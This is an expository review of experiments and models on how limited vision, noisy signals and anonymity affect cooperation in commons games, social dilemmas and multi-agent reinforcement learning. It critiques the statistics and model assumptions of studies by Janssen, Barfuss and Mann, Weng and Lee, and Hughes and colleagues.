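The first prediction held in the first period, when groups with the limited view collected more tokens than groups with full view (p = 0.08). But the advantage did not last, and the second prediction failed over time. Each further period of chat added about 52 tokens to a group's harvest with full view but only about 20 with the limited view. Without chat, harvests fell by about 30 tokens per period with the limited view and by about 6 with full view.

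These figures come from a regression on all 132 group periods. Its other coefficients make it possible to work out when the limited view stops being an advantage. The model gives groups with the limited view a head start of 35.9 tokens, but this is not yet the first-period difference, because the learning effects already apply once in the first period. Without chat, the difference between the two views in period k is

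35.9 − (29.8 − 6.3)k = 35.9 − 23.5k,

which reaches zero at k = 1.5. The limited view is therefore worth about 12 extra tokens in the first period and costs 11 in the second and 35 in the third. With chat, the difference is 35.9 − 31.8k, which reaches zero at k = 1.1. The predicted harvests are:

| Period under the same conditions | Full view, no chat | Six cells, no chat | Full view, chat | Six cells, chat |
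|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 293 | 306 | 411 | 416 |
| Second | 287 | 276 | 463 | 436 |
| Third | 281 | 246 | 515 | 456 |

The no-chat columns are for groups that had not chatted before. Groups that had chatted in the first three periods collected about 98 tokens more in each later period without chat, so the effect of talking lasted. Over three periods, groups with the limited view collected 33 fewer tokens without chat and 83 fewer with it. These losses are much smaller than what a group could gain from talking.

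The turning point is uncertain. The head start of 35.9 has a standard error of 32.0, so it may well be zero, in which case the limited view is a disadvantage from the first period on. If the true value is one standard error higher, the advantage lasts almost until the third period. The evidence that the views lead to different trends is stronger. If the estimates are independent, the trends differ by 2.5 standard errors with chat and 1.9 without. Janssen tests each trend only against zero, which doesn't establish that the trends differ from each other.

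Janssen also counts p-values up to 0.1 as significant. At that threshold, a test has up to a one in ten chance of finding an effect where there is none, and there are about ten tests besides the regression. At least one reported value is puzzling, a p of 0.06 for the drop in earnings when chat stopped under full view. With four groups, the two-sided version of that test can't give less than 0.125. Janssen may have used a one-sided test or kept the excluded group in the calculation.

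### Why seeing less might help at first

Janssen's explanation is that most players optimistically expect others to harvest at a moderate pace, and harvest moderately themselves. Under full view, they soon see someone harvesting faster and speed up. With a six-cell view, they may not notice until late in the period, and in the meantime tokens keep growing back. Marrocoli (2018) also interprets the result as evidence that seeing others harvest fast leads people to do the same.

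Results from other games make this plausible. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, cooperators gave 9.1 units on average when the others all gave the same amount, and 5.8 when the others' contributions varied widely. So people may react to a single free rider even when the group is fairly generous overall. Players who can see the whole field, with everyone's running total at the top of the screen, can easily spot a free rider.

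But a player with a small view also has more trouble finding tokens. A group that harvests slowly because it has to search would leave more time for regrowth, even if nobody cared what the others did. This could not have made much difference at the start, when a full circle contained about 28 tokens, enough to keep any player busy, but it could matter once tokens had become scarce. The last few clusters may have survived because nobody found them.

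The radius hid both distant tokens and distant people, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Separating them would have required two more conditions, one in which players see all the tokens but only nearby people, and one in which they see all the people but only nearby tokens. Such designs are practical. *Group Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (2012) describes sessions in which groups of 7 to 12 people collected food while experimenters varied the visibility of food and of other foragers separately, as Goldstone and colleagues had done earlier. Food in those sessions arrived at a set rate no matter how much people took, so the foragers had nothing to conserve.

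The later decline is harder to explain by optimism, because after one or two periods everyone has seen the field run out of tokens. Perhaps players with the full view know who took most of them, while players with the limited view see only that the tokens are gone and suspect everyone. The most direct test would have been to ask players what they believed about each other, which Janssen did not do.

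### Separating scarce tokens from visible cheats

A computer model can vary what agents respond to while giving them all the same kind of view. Janssen and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, built one for a chapter in *The Complexity of Social Norms*, edited by Xenitidou and Edmonds (2014). Twenty agents harvest a 30 × 30 field with the same regrowth rule for 1,000 steps. Each has a threshold T, initially 4, and takes a token only if at least T of the eight neighboring cells hold tokens. This rule is best for the group in the long run. Agents can see between 1 and 10 cells, depending on the run.

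An agent can lose faith in the rule in two ways:

- It sees fewer tokens than it expects. An agent with a threshold of 4 expects half of the cells around it to be full. If only a share d is full, and d is below one half, its threshold becomes 0.9T + 0.1 × 8d.
- It sees another agent take a token with too few neighbors. Its threshold then becomes 0.9T + 0.1u, where u is the number of neighbors that the taken token had.

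Suppose an agent is in an area where only a quarter of the cells are full. Its threshold drops from 4 to 3.8, then to 3.62 and 3.46. Agents round their thresholds to whole numbers when they harvest, so after three such steps the agent starts taking tokens with only three neighbors. Favorable observations move the threshold back toward the value currently in use. If the program follows the printed equations, that value is by then 3, so the agent never returns to 4, and a short time in a sparse area can permanently reduce its restraint.

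Janssen and Ostrom switched the two responses on and off, with and without one selfish agent that takes every token it can. They ran each combination 100 times. The effect of a wider view depended on what agents responded to:

| Agents respond to | Selfish agents | Effect of a wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Slightly fewer tokens, because agents find more of them |
| Scarcity | None | More tokens, because agents misjudge the field less often |
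| Scarcity | One | Few tokens whatever the view |
| Visible cheating | One | Beyond three cells, agents see the cheat and lower their thresholds |

With a very wide view, agents that responded to cheating also saw how rare it was, and their thresholds recovered a little. Occasional mistakes did little damage unless agents responded to scarcity. In that case, even a 2% error rate lowered the thresholds noticeably, though less with a wider view.

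In this model, cooperation holds up better when agents see more of the resource, but worse when they see more of the cheats. A vision radius that changes both at once could therefore raise or lower cooperation in a human group. The short summary published with the program, *Vulnerability of Cooperation Due to Limited Vision* (Janssen, 2010), mentions only the harm from reduced visibility, stating that it leads even a population entirely of cooperating conditional cooperators to end in defection.

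The first row of the table also supports the idea that people with a small view harvested less simply because they found less. The agents in that row never react to one another, yet they still leave slightly more tokens when they see less. The model can't show how much this affected the students, who started without a shared rule and knew the game would end after four minutes.

### Promises that nobody can check

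In the chat logs, most groups of students discussed leaving single tokens alone. This helps preserve the supply because an isolated token can seed eight empty cells, and once someone takes it, its own cell has no neighbor to regrow from. A token surrounded by eight others has no empty cells to seed, and once taken, its cell refills in 100 seconds on average. Groups also divided the field into four corners and a middle. Some agreed to wait at the beginning, and many planned to go "crazy" in the last 30 seconds and take whatever remained.

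Players with the limited view made the same kinds of rules but followed them less well. Dividing the field into five parts helps players avoid competition, but it puts them out of each other's sight. The center of a corner area is roughly 14 cells from the center of the next corner and 10 from the middle of the field, so a player who stays in their own area can't tell whether the others are keeping to the agreed pace. A few groups got around this by gathering in the middle at the start of the period, where they could see that everyone was waiting.

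Communities with real commons often choose rules that are easy to check without watching the whole resource. Janssen and Ostrom describe Alpine villages whose farmers all cut timber on one agreed day and then distribute equal stacks by lot. Anyone who cuts on another day is obviously breaking the rule. In many irrigation systems, farmers take water in a fixed order, so the next farmer arrives at the canal just when the previous one should stop.

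Janssen measured how well players kept to their rules by counting the tokens around each token when a player took it. Groups that had chatted took tokens with more neighbors. This habit continued after the chat ended if players had a full view, but it faded if their view was limited. By the sixth period, players with the limited view harvested much like groups that had never talked.

In the statistical tests for this comparison, Janssen concludes from p = 0.05 that two distributions are similar and from p = 0.19 that two others differ. A low p-value is evidence of a difference, so the conclusions should be the other way around. The numbers may instead be the test's measure of distance between two distributions, for which 0.05 would mean very similar and 0.19 less so. Janssen's conclusions would then make sense, but this is a guess. The decline in the average number of neighbors under the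 limited view doesn't depend on these tests.

### Harvesting when nobody is in range

If players break promises because nobody can check them, they should behave worse when nobody can see them. For players with the limited view, Janssen compared the tokens they took when another player was in range with those they took when nobody was. The tokens taken unseen had fewer neighboring tokens on average, and the difference was clearest in periods with chat, when the group had probably agreed on a rule. Janssen concludes that unseen players were tempted to take tokens they should have left.

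This fits with other experiments, cited by Janssen, in which people cooperated more when they felt watched. However, players chose where to go, and places without other players differ from places with them. Near the edge of the field, a player can be seen from fewer cells, and tokens have fewer neighbors. A corner cell has three neighboring cells instead of eight, and a player there sees 35 cells instead of 113. Players may also gather where tokens are dense, which would make a lone player more likely to be in a sparse area. Either effect would produce fewer neighboring tokens in unseen harvests, even if being watched did not change how players behaved.

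The full-view groups could serve as a control. Their players were always visible, but one could still sort their harvests by whether anybody was within six cells. If the harvests with nobody nearby also had fewer neighboring tokens, location would explain at least part of the effect. Janssen reports the comparison only for the limited view. The difference was larger in periods with chat, which is some evidence for temptation, since the edges of the field were the same in every period. But chat also led players to spread out into corners, so the evidence is not conclusive.

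### When talking costs time

In the first experiment, players could talk without losing harvesting time. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) added 22 new groups who could chat only while harvesting, so players had to stop collecting tokens for a moment to type a message. With the six-cell view, a message reached only those within range, so players who had spread out over the field could neither see nor talk to one another.

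Groups wrote far less under these conditions, about 7 to 11 messages per period instead of 45 to 54. Chat still raised harvests, but by less than free chat did. Some groups needed very few messages. One full-view group averaged 325 tokens without chat and 524 with it, after sending 14 short messages in three periods, mostly about waiting and sharing. Among the groups that could chat from the start, one never did, and it had the lowest harvest.

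Janssen and colleagues found no significant effect of the limited view in the combined data from all 44 groups. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but they mainly compared averages over three periods. If a group gains a little in the first period and loses more in the third, the average hides much of the change. The new regression also assumes that harvests change at the same rate under both views, so it can't detect the difference in trends that was the main finding in 2013.

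The new groups offer an independent check, because their harvests appear group by group. Averaged by condition, they are:

| Tokens per period | Full view | Six-cell view |
|---|---|---|
| No chat, periods 1–3 | 345 | 333 |
| Costly chat in periods 4–6, same groups | 433 | 388 |
| Costly chat, periods 1–3 | 421 | 397 |
| No chat in periods 4–6, same groups | 379 | 356 |

The first row repeats the 2013 no-chat condition with seven new full-view groups and five new limited-view groups. The limited-view groups harvested an average of 12 fewer tokens per period, close to the average loss of 11 that the 2013 regression predicts. Full-view groups also harvested more in the other three rows. But harvests varied much more than this between groups under identical conditions. With full view and costly chat from the start, group averages ranged from 304 to 528. The new data are therefore consistent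 with either a small loss from limited sight or none. Without figures for single periods, they can't confirm that limited sight helps at first.

Full view may also make results more extreme. Among groups that got costly chat in the second half, the three with the largest improvements (39%, 41% and 61%) all had full view. The median improvement was similar, though, at 14% with full view and 15% without. A group that finds a good plan may need to see the whole field to get the most out of it. With so few groups, the pattern could also be chance.

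Researchers still use the token field. Four players share a 26 × 26 version in *Learning from regulatory failure*, an experiment on how groups enforce their rules. The new groups of 2014 seem to be the only replication of the six-cell comparison.

### Who gains when acts are hidden

Limited information can make members' shares more unequal without changing the group's total. Janssen expected free riders to benefit most from a limited view, because the others would go on restraining their harvests for longer, but did not test this. *The effect of information in a behavioral irrigation experiment* (2015) found a similar pattern among players who maintained a shared canal, where those upstream could take water first. When players had less information about the others' actions, average group performance did not change, but contributions and water became more unequal. This inequality was linked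 to a weaker ability to cope with disturbances, so limited information may still harm groups when something goes wrong.

More information does not always increase cooperation. Janssen and Ostrom cite a public goods experiment by Villena and Zecchetto in which more specific information about each player's actions reduced cooperation. By contrast, Javaid and Falk found that Pakistani farmers cooperated more in an irrigation game when everyone's water use was public. *Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems* (Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy, 2015) describes this result and one by Kreitmair, whose groups cooperated more when players could choose whether to reveal their contributions than when they revealed nothing or had to reveal everything. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020)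 also reports that voluntary sharing can lead people to take less from a common resource than mandatory sharing does.

One reason may be that generous players are more willing to show what they did. Conditional cooperators would then see mostly good examples, whereas mandatory disclosure also shows them every free rider. A six-cell radius, by contrast, hides cooperators and free riders alike, and a player who wants to break a promise can walk out of range.

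## Learners who cannot tell which game they are playing

The students in the token field knew the payoff of each choice because they had read the instructions, but a learner may not know the payoffs. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied two learners who are unsure whether defecting is to their advantage. This part of their work is a mathematical model with no map or observation window. The agents only choose between cooperating and defecting, and they receive a noisy signal about which of two games they are playing.

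### Two games and a noisy signal

In each round, chance picks a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt with equal probability. The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. An agent's reward is:

| Agent | Partner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | −1 |
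| Defects | Cooperates | 6 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in what an agent earns by defecting against a cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it earns 6, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt it earns 2, so the agent does best by matching its partner. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating in the Stag Hunt earns 6p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above one quarter.

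Each agent receives its own signal naming the game, which is wrong with probability ν. At ν = 0 the signal is perfect, and at ν = 0.5 it is useless. Bayes's rule gives the probability B that the game is s when the signal is o:

B(o, s) = O(s, o) P(s) / Σ O(s′, o) P(s′),

where P(s) is how often game s occurs, O(s, o) is the chance of signal o in game s, and the sum runs over both games. Because the games are equally common, a signal of "Prisoner's Dilemma" is right with probability 1 − ν. With ν = 0.2, the agent is in a Stag Hunt in 20% of the rounds in which it sees that signal.

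The agents treat the signal as the truth and learn from experience what each action earns after it. If 20% of that experience comes from Stag Hunts, the Stag Hunt's payoffs make up 20% of what they learn. The agents do not calculate this mixture, but Barfuss and Mann use Bayes's rule to work it out without simulating every round.

### Learning from averages

A learner that updates after every round is at the mercy of luck. Barfuss and Mann removed luck by assuming that both agents keep their policies fixed for an unlimited number of rounds before each update. The probability X(o, a) that an agent takes action a after signal o then changes to

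X(o, a) exp[αβ δ(o, a)] / Σ X(o, b) exp[αβ δ(o, b)],

where the sum runs over both actions b. Here δ is the average prediction error, or how much better the action turned out than the agent's current estimate. The learning rate α sets the size of each step, and β sets how strongly the agent favors the action that looks better, so a low β means more exploration. In words, an action that does better than the alternative becomes more likely, and the denominator keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

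Suppose the signals are useless, the agent cooperates half the time, and its partner cooperates 60% of the time. Cooperating earns 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 on average. Defecting earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, since 4 is the average of 6 and 2. With Barfuss and Mann's settings, one update raises the agent's cooperation from 50% to about 52.5%. If the partner cooperated 40% of the time, the update would lower the agent's cooperation to about 47.5%.

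The agents have no memory, so they can't reciprocate or punish. Their choices also don't affect which game comes next. Any cooperation that survives must therefore benefit the cooperating agent within the same round.

### How much noise it takes

When the signals are useless, each agent in effect plays the average of the two games:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5 | −1 |
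| Agent defects | 4 | 0 |

This average game is itself a Stag Hunt. An agent whose partner cooperates would lose 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is stable. The agent would still gain just as much by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can no longer do so without also defecting in the Stag Hunts, where it would lose more than it gained.

The signals don't have to be completely useless for this to work. After a signal of "Prisoner's Dilemma", defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 6(1 − ν) + 2ν, or 6 − 4ν. This drops below 5 when ν exceeds 0.25. The other pattern that matters is following the signals, where both agents cooperate after "Stag Hunt" and defect after "Prisoner's Dilemma". The payoffs imply:

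| Noise ν | Gain from defecting after "Prisoner's Dilemma" if the partner always cooperates | Is always cooperating stable? | Average reward if both follow the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | No | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | No | 2.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | No | 2.18 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | Yes, with a reward of 5 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes, with a reward of 5 | 2.00 |

Barfuss and Mann ran their equations from 100 random starting policies at each noise level. With perfect signals, the agents learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, a combination that gives an average reward of 2.5. Slight noise lowered their rewards because they kept following the signals and sometimes defected in a Stag Hunt by mistake. Above a critical noise level, cooperating whichever signal they received became stable and gave a reward of 5. In a small range of noise levels, agents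 could end up with a reward of 0, about 2 or 5, depending on their starting policies. Under heavier noise, the only possible outcomes were 0 and 5.

Mutual defection, which earns a reward of 0, is stable at every noise level, and noise makes it more likely. In the Stag Hunt with perfect signals, an agent learns to cooperate if its partner does so more than a quarter of the time. With useless signals, the partner must cooperate more than half the time. For slow learners with uniformly random starting policies, a rough calculation gives a 16% chance of ending in mutual defection in both games when signals are perfect, and a 50% chance when they are useless. Useless signals double the reward of pairs that learn to cooperate, but fewer pairs do, so the average reward over all starts rises only from about 2.1 to 2.5.

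### When only one agent is uncertain

Barfuss and Mann then gave one agent perfect signals and the other noisy ones. Under slight noise, only the poorly informed agent earned less. Under heavy noise, that agent learned to cooperate in every round, while the well-informed agent cooperated in the Stag Hunt and defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The well-informed agent earns 5 in the Stag Hunt and 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an average of 5.5, while its partner earns 5 and −1, an average of 2. This exploitation is stable because the partner would do worse by defecting. It would earn 2 in the Stag Hunt and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an average of 1.

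This makes shared ignorance fragile. Suppose that each agent can choose whether to find out which game it is in, and that pairs settle on the cooperative outcomes just described. The agent's average reward is then:

| | Partner stays ignorant | Partner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays ignorant | 5 | 2 |
| Agent finds out | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Deciding whether to find out which game they are playing is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma for the two agents. Finding out raises an agent's payoff by 0.5 whatever its partner does, and lowers the partner's by 3. If both find out, each is back to a payoff of 2.5.

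Barfuss and Mann did not model this choice, but they draw a similar conclusion. They expect helpful uncertainty would have to come from the environment or from an authority that controls the flow of information, since competing individuals are unlikely to evolve it. Agents with memory might do better. An agent that noticed its average falling from 5 to 2 could stop cooperating until its partner cooperated, much as the fishers judged an unseen partner by their own catch.

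One player's information advantage can hurt or help the other player. Basar and Ho (1974) compared two models of two-player games. In a duopoly, better information for one firm raised its own profit and lowered its competitor's. In the other model, better information for either player reduced both players' costs.

### How often ignorance helps

The benefit depends on the mix of games. If 80% of rounds were Prisoner's Dilemmas, defecting against a cooperator would earn 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 on average, so ignorant agents could not sustain cooperation and would earn 0. Well-informed agents could still cooperate in the Stag Hunts and would average 1. With these payoffs, ignorance can help only if Prisoner's Dilemmas make up less than three quarters of the rounds.

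Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, looked for such benefits more systematically. Their players face one of two Prisoner's Dilemmas, one with a larger benefit from cooperation, and their choices determine which game comes next. Players remember the previous round and tend to copy others who are more successful. Kleshnina and colleagues compared populations that knew the current game with populations that did not.

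Small changes to the rules could reverse the result. In one example, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 1.8 in the better game or 1.3 in the worse one. Any defection sends the players to the worse game for one round. Players who knew which game they were in mostly cooperated, and players who did not know mostly defected. Kleshnina and colleagues then changed one rule, so that the players could leave the worse game only if at least one of them cooperated. Both groups now cooperated often, and the uninformed players cooperated more.

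The uninformed players in the changed game relied on win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects otherwise. Players who knew the game could drift toward slightly different strategies, which let defectors spread.

The next game can depend on the current game and the players' choices, without chance, in 64 ways. Knowing the current game made no difference to cooperation in 21 of them and increased it in a clear majority of the rest. Ignorance had a sizable benefit in only two, for some payoffs. Kleshnina and colleagues compared only full knowledge with none, so they did not test the partial noise or unequal information that Barfuss and Mann studied.

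### Exploration on a lattice

Missing information had the opposite effect in a larger group of learners. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 stationary agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose edges wrap around. In each round, every agent chooses one action and plays it in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its four neighbors. It observes only its own action and its neighbors' actions from the previous round, so there are 32 possible observations.

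Two agents who both cooperate get 1 each, and two who both defect get 0. A defector gets 1 + D against a cooperator, who gets −D, and Weng and Lee varied D from 0.1 to 0.4. All 900 agents used the same neural network, so they were not independent learners. They explored a lot early in training and less later, and Weng and Lee varied the amount of exploration. After 95,000 steps, Weng and Lee switched off learning and measured cooperation for another 5,000. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and they cooperated even less when D was larger.

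Weng and Lee attribute this partly to partial observability. An agent sees its neighbors' last actions but not how far training has progressed or how much everyone is exploring. Four cooperating neighbors may be reliable partners at one stage and may have cooperated by chance at another, yet the network has to respond to both in the same way. To test this, Weng and Lee added the missing information to what each agent observes:

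| Added information | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | Fell steadily as exploration increased |
| Current level of exploration | Slightly higher at low and medium exploration, lower than with no added information at high exploration |
| Training progress | Much higher, but only in a narrow middle range |
| Both | Stable, rising slightly as exploration increased |

Giving the agents both the exploration level and training progress as inputs clearly helped, but missing information may not fully explain why. Exploration fell linearly over the same 95,000 steps as training, so the agents' progress through a run could already be worked out from the exploration level. Adding the second signal therefore gave them no new information during training, yet it made a large difference. How the network used its inputs must also have mattered.

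Sharing a network among all agents may also have contributed. When Weng and Lee split the agents at random into ten groups with separate networks, cooperation partly recovered at high exploration. But the groups cooperated much less overall, so Weng and Lee had to lower their threshold for a collapse from 55% cooperation to 15%. They also write in their summary that random networks of neighbors eliminate cooperation, but in their results a random network with four neighbors per agent did about as well as the lattice. Cooperation was low throughout only in a small-world network, which has some long-range links.

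Some of the cooperation lost to exploration may never have been stable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyzed learners in a one-round game in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. Defecting is always better in this game, but optimistic learners can keep cooperating if they choose at random in less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of rounds, because they then try defection too rarely to learn its true value. In the lattice game, D = 0.25 makes the benefit five times the cost, which would put this limit at 55%. The figure doesn't carry over, because the learning methods differ and the lattice agents play repeatedly, but a similar effect could explain part of the decline in cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that exploration can also promote cooperation.

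### Why the two results are compatible

The noise in Barfuss and Mann's model helps cooperation because it mixes a game that rewards defection with one that rewards cooperation, and the average rewards cooperation. On the lattice, every round is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. Averaging Prisoner's Dilemmas gives another Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that confuses an early stage of training with a late one is still better off defecting within the round.

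Cooperation on the lattice must have another source, most likely agents responding to what their neighbors did. To respond this way, an agent has to learn what its neighbors' behavior means, and the missing information makes that harder. Barfuss and Mann's agents never see what their partner did, but above the critical noise level they don't need that information to cooperate.

In another model by Geng and colleagues, agents meet changing partners. They see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume the partner is good. They cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. An agent that defects saves c now but loses b in the next round if the next partner sees its bad reputation. Cooperation is therefore stable only if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight on the next round's reward. With γ = 0.9 and b twice as large as c, agents must see reputations at least 56% of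 the time. Hiding reputations more often lowers q, which makes this condition harder to meet.

### Noise about the game and a limited window

Barfuss and Mann's noise hides only the payoffs, whereas an observation window in a gridworld usually hides both resources and what other agents do. The students who harvested more in their first period with a six-cell view, for example, knew the payoffs and may simply have been slower to notice overharvesting.

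Equally strong noise also leaves both agents equally ignorant, whereas two agents in different places rarely know the same things. In Clean Up, for example, one may see the river and the other the orchard. An agent can also move to find out more. Unequal information is therefore normal in a gridworld, and in Barfuss and Mann's model it leads to exploitation.

Barfuss and Mann also tested a limited view with a single agent searching for a goal on an 11-cell map. An agent that could sense only whether there was a wall to its east or west earned about a tenth as much reward as one that knew its exact position. Remembering its last action or its previous observation halved the gap. In this task, hiding the agent's position only made the goal harder to reach.

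In some settings, a limited observation window could still act like noise about which game an agent is playing. In Commons Harvest, for example, an agent eating from a patch may be unable to see whether a rival is nearby. Leaving the last apples benefits the agent only if no rival is there to eat them. An agent that can't tell may always leave them if rivals are rare enough. But a rival with a wider window could see that the patch is unguarded and take what the agent left.

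## Knowing who did what in the Clean Up game

Players can know the rules and see most of the map without knowing which of the others has been doing the work. Students in Janssen's token field could always tell one another apart because every dot had a number. In their 2025 Clean Up experiment, Hughes and colleagues removed such labels and the record of how much each player had cleaned.

### Colors and contribution bars

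The 120 participants, aged 21.5 on average, played in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions, and half of the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and five bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were lavender, and players saw only their own bar. Players earned points by eating apples, and everyone received £15 plus half a penny per point. In both conditions, players could spend 4 points to fine another player 40.

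The observation window was 27 × 27 cells throughout, and the map was 23 × 16. A player in the middle could see the whole map, and a player in a corner could see 14 × 14 = 196 of its 368 cells, or 53%. Part of the map was out of sight in 94.3% of steps, but this window hid much less than the six-cell circle did in the token field.

The bars also gave players information about events outside their window. A player at the far end of the orchard might not see the whole river, but could learn from the bars who had been cleaning and who had not. The identifiable condition therefore let players tell one another apart and gave them a record of acts they had not seen. Hughes and colleagues always changed these two things together.

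To check that their version of the game was a social dilemma, the researchers counted players as cooperators if they cleaned for at least 76 of the 2,000 steps in an episode. When all five players cooperated, they ate 372 apples each on average. A lone free rider among four cooperators ate 465. When nobody cooperated, players ate 110 each, and a lone cooperator ate 150. Players therefore had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, since cleaning left them no worse off even when their partners did little.

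### How much anonymity cost

The averages per group and episode were:

| | Identifiable | Anonymous | Test statistic F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 199.4 |
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). When players were identifiable, groups cleaned 18% more and earned 25% more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in return runs from 144 to 339 points. The order of the conditions had no significant effect, and groups did not improve significantly between the first and last episode of a condition.

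In a questionnaire, 94% of players said they had paid attention to the five bars, compared with 33% for the single bar. They also rated how much they cared what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

Anonymity reduced cooperation in this game, but Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that it destroys cooperation. Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, 196 per player compared with about 245. The identifiable groups also fell well short of the 372 apples that players ate when all five cooperated, though comparing points with apples is rough because fines also affect points.

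### Colors, records or both

Colors without bars would have let players keep track only of the cleaning they saw themselves. Bars without colors would have shown that somebody was free-riding, but not which figure on the map it was. An experiment without a map suggests that the combination matters. Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, had groups of five students divide 20 tokens between themselves and a shared fund. They varied whether players saw photographs of their group and whether they saw each member's contribution. The average share of tokens that players contributed was:

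| | Individual contributions hidden | Individual contributions shown |
|---|---|---|
| No photographs | 30.3% | 26.9% |
| Photographs | 39.5% | 48.1% |

Neither change alone made a significant difference compared with the 30.3% baseline, but both together raised contributions by 59%. The baseline is uncertain because only 20 people played under those conditions.

Revealing players' identities but not their contributions can even reduce cooperation. In *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, Hoenow (2025) ran a one-round game with 144 villagers in Namibia. Participants gave an average of 3.31 of their 10 coins when they knew which three people they were playing with and 4.44 when they did not. Contributions stayed secret in both cases. The difference was only marginally significant in the full sample (p = 0.065) but clearer among the 114 participants who had answered both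 comprehension questions correctly (p = 0.009). Hoenow suggests that seeing particular neighbors may bring out rivalries, while participants may think of unnamed partners simply as fellow villagers.

Records of past behavior can also affect cooperation without identities. In an online game with 759 participants, Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game*, found that faces or names alone had no effect. A graph of the co-players' past cooperation raised participants' cooperation if the record was good and lowered it if the record was bad. The co-players were computer programs with preset choices, so participants could react to their records but had little reason to build a good one of their own. In Clean Up, the bars let players see the others' conduct and also exposed their own.

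These results make it plausible that players in Clean Up responded to seeing each individual's record. But a color only distinguishes figures on the screen, unlike a photograph of a real person. Identifiable players may also have cleaned partly to avoid fines, since a player who knows that the red figure never cleans can fine it. Hughes and colleagues did not vary the fines, so the experiment can't show how much the fines contributed.

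### A reward for keeping up with the group

To model the human results, Hughes and colleagues trained independent learners that cared about their reputation. Besides its reward for apples, each agent received

r = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The first term penalizes an agent for cleaning less than average, and the second for cleaning more. Each agent had its own fixed weights, with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20.

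Suppose α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, and that the five agents' cleaning levels are 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1, for an average of 3. The agent at 1 is two units behind and receives −2.7 × 2 = −5.4. The agent at 5 is two units ahead and receives −0.18 × 2 = −0.36. The penalty for falling behind is 15 times the penalty for being ahead by the same amount. The three agents at the average receive no penalty.

Hughes and colleagues interpret this as competitive altruism, in which people try to appear more generous than their peers. The formula fits a wish to keep up with others better than a wish to outdo them, because an agent does best by matching the average exactly. It also gives agents no reason to start cleaning. If all five levels are 0, no agent is penalized. But if one agent's level rises to 5, the average becomes 1, and each of the other four receives −2.7 until it cleans too or the cleaner's level falls.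 An agent's level rises by 1 with each step of cleaning and otherwise shrinks by 3% per step, so it halves in about 23 steps.

The printed formula probably leaves out a scaling factor. Hughes and colleagues report that, after training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples, which averaged about 0.12 per agent per step. But with the printed weights, one step of cleaning by one agent puts each of the others another 0.2 behind the average. For an agent already below average, this adds a penalty of 0.54 at that step alone, more than four times the average reward from apples.

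Hughes and colleagues trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, drawing five at random for every episode. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the information about cleaning. They did not remove it entirely, because people can still follow a nearby player for a short time even when everyone looks the same. The trained agents then played in 24 groups per condition:

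| | Identifiable agents | Anonymous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Collective return | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Anonymity reduced all three measures for the agents, as it did for people, but the effect sizes can't be compared because the games differed. The agents' episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and their orchard was much more sensitive to pollution. With 30% of the river polluted, apples grew at full speed in the human version but at only 6% of that speed in the agents' version.

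The agreement between people and agents is also weaker evidence for a reputation motive than it may seem, because the agents compute their penalties from the same information that the experimenters made noisy. An agent that can't tell whether it is behind gets an unreliable penalty for being behind, so it predictably cleans less. The model shows only that a wish to keep up with others could produce the human pattern.

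It is less clear what information the identifiable agents had about players out of view. Hughes and colleagues first describe a record of all five players' cleaning, but their supplement states that the agents received this record only for players in view. If the supplement is right, people had an advantage over the agents, because the bars shown to people covered the whole group.

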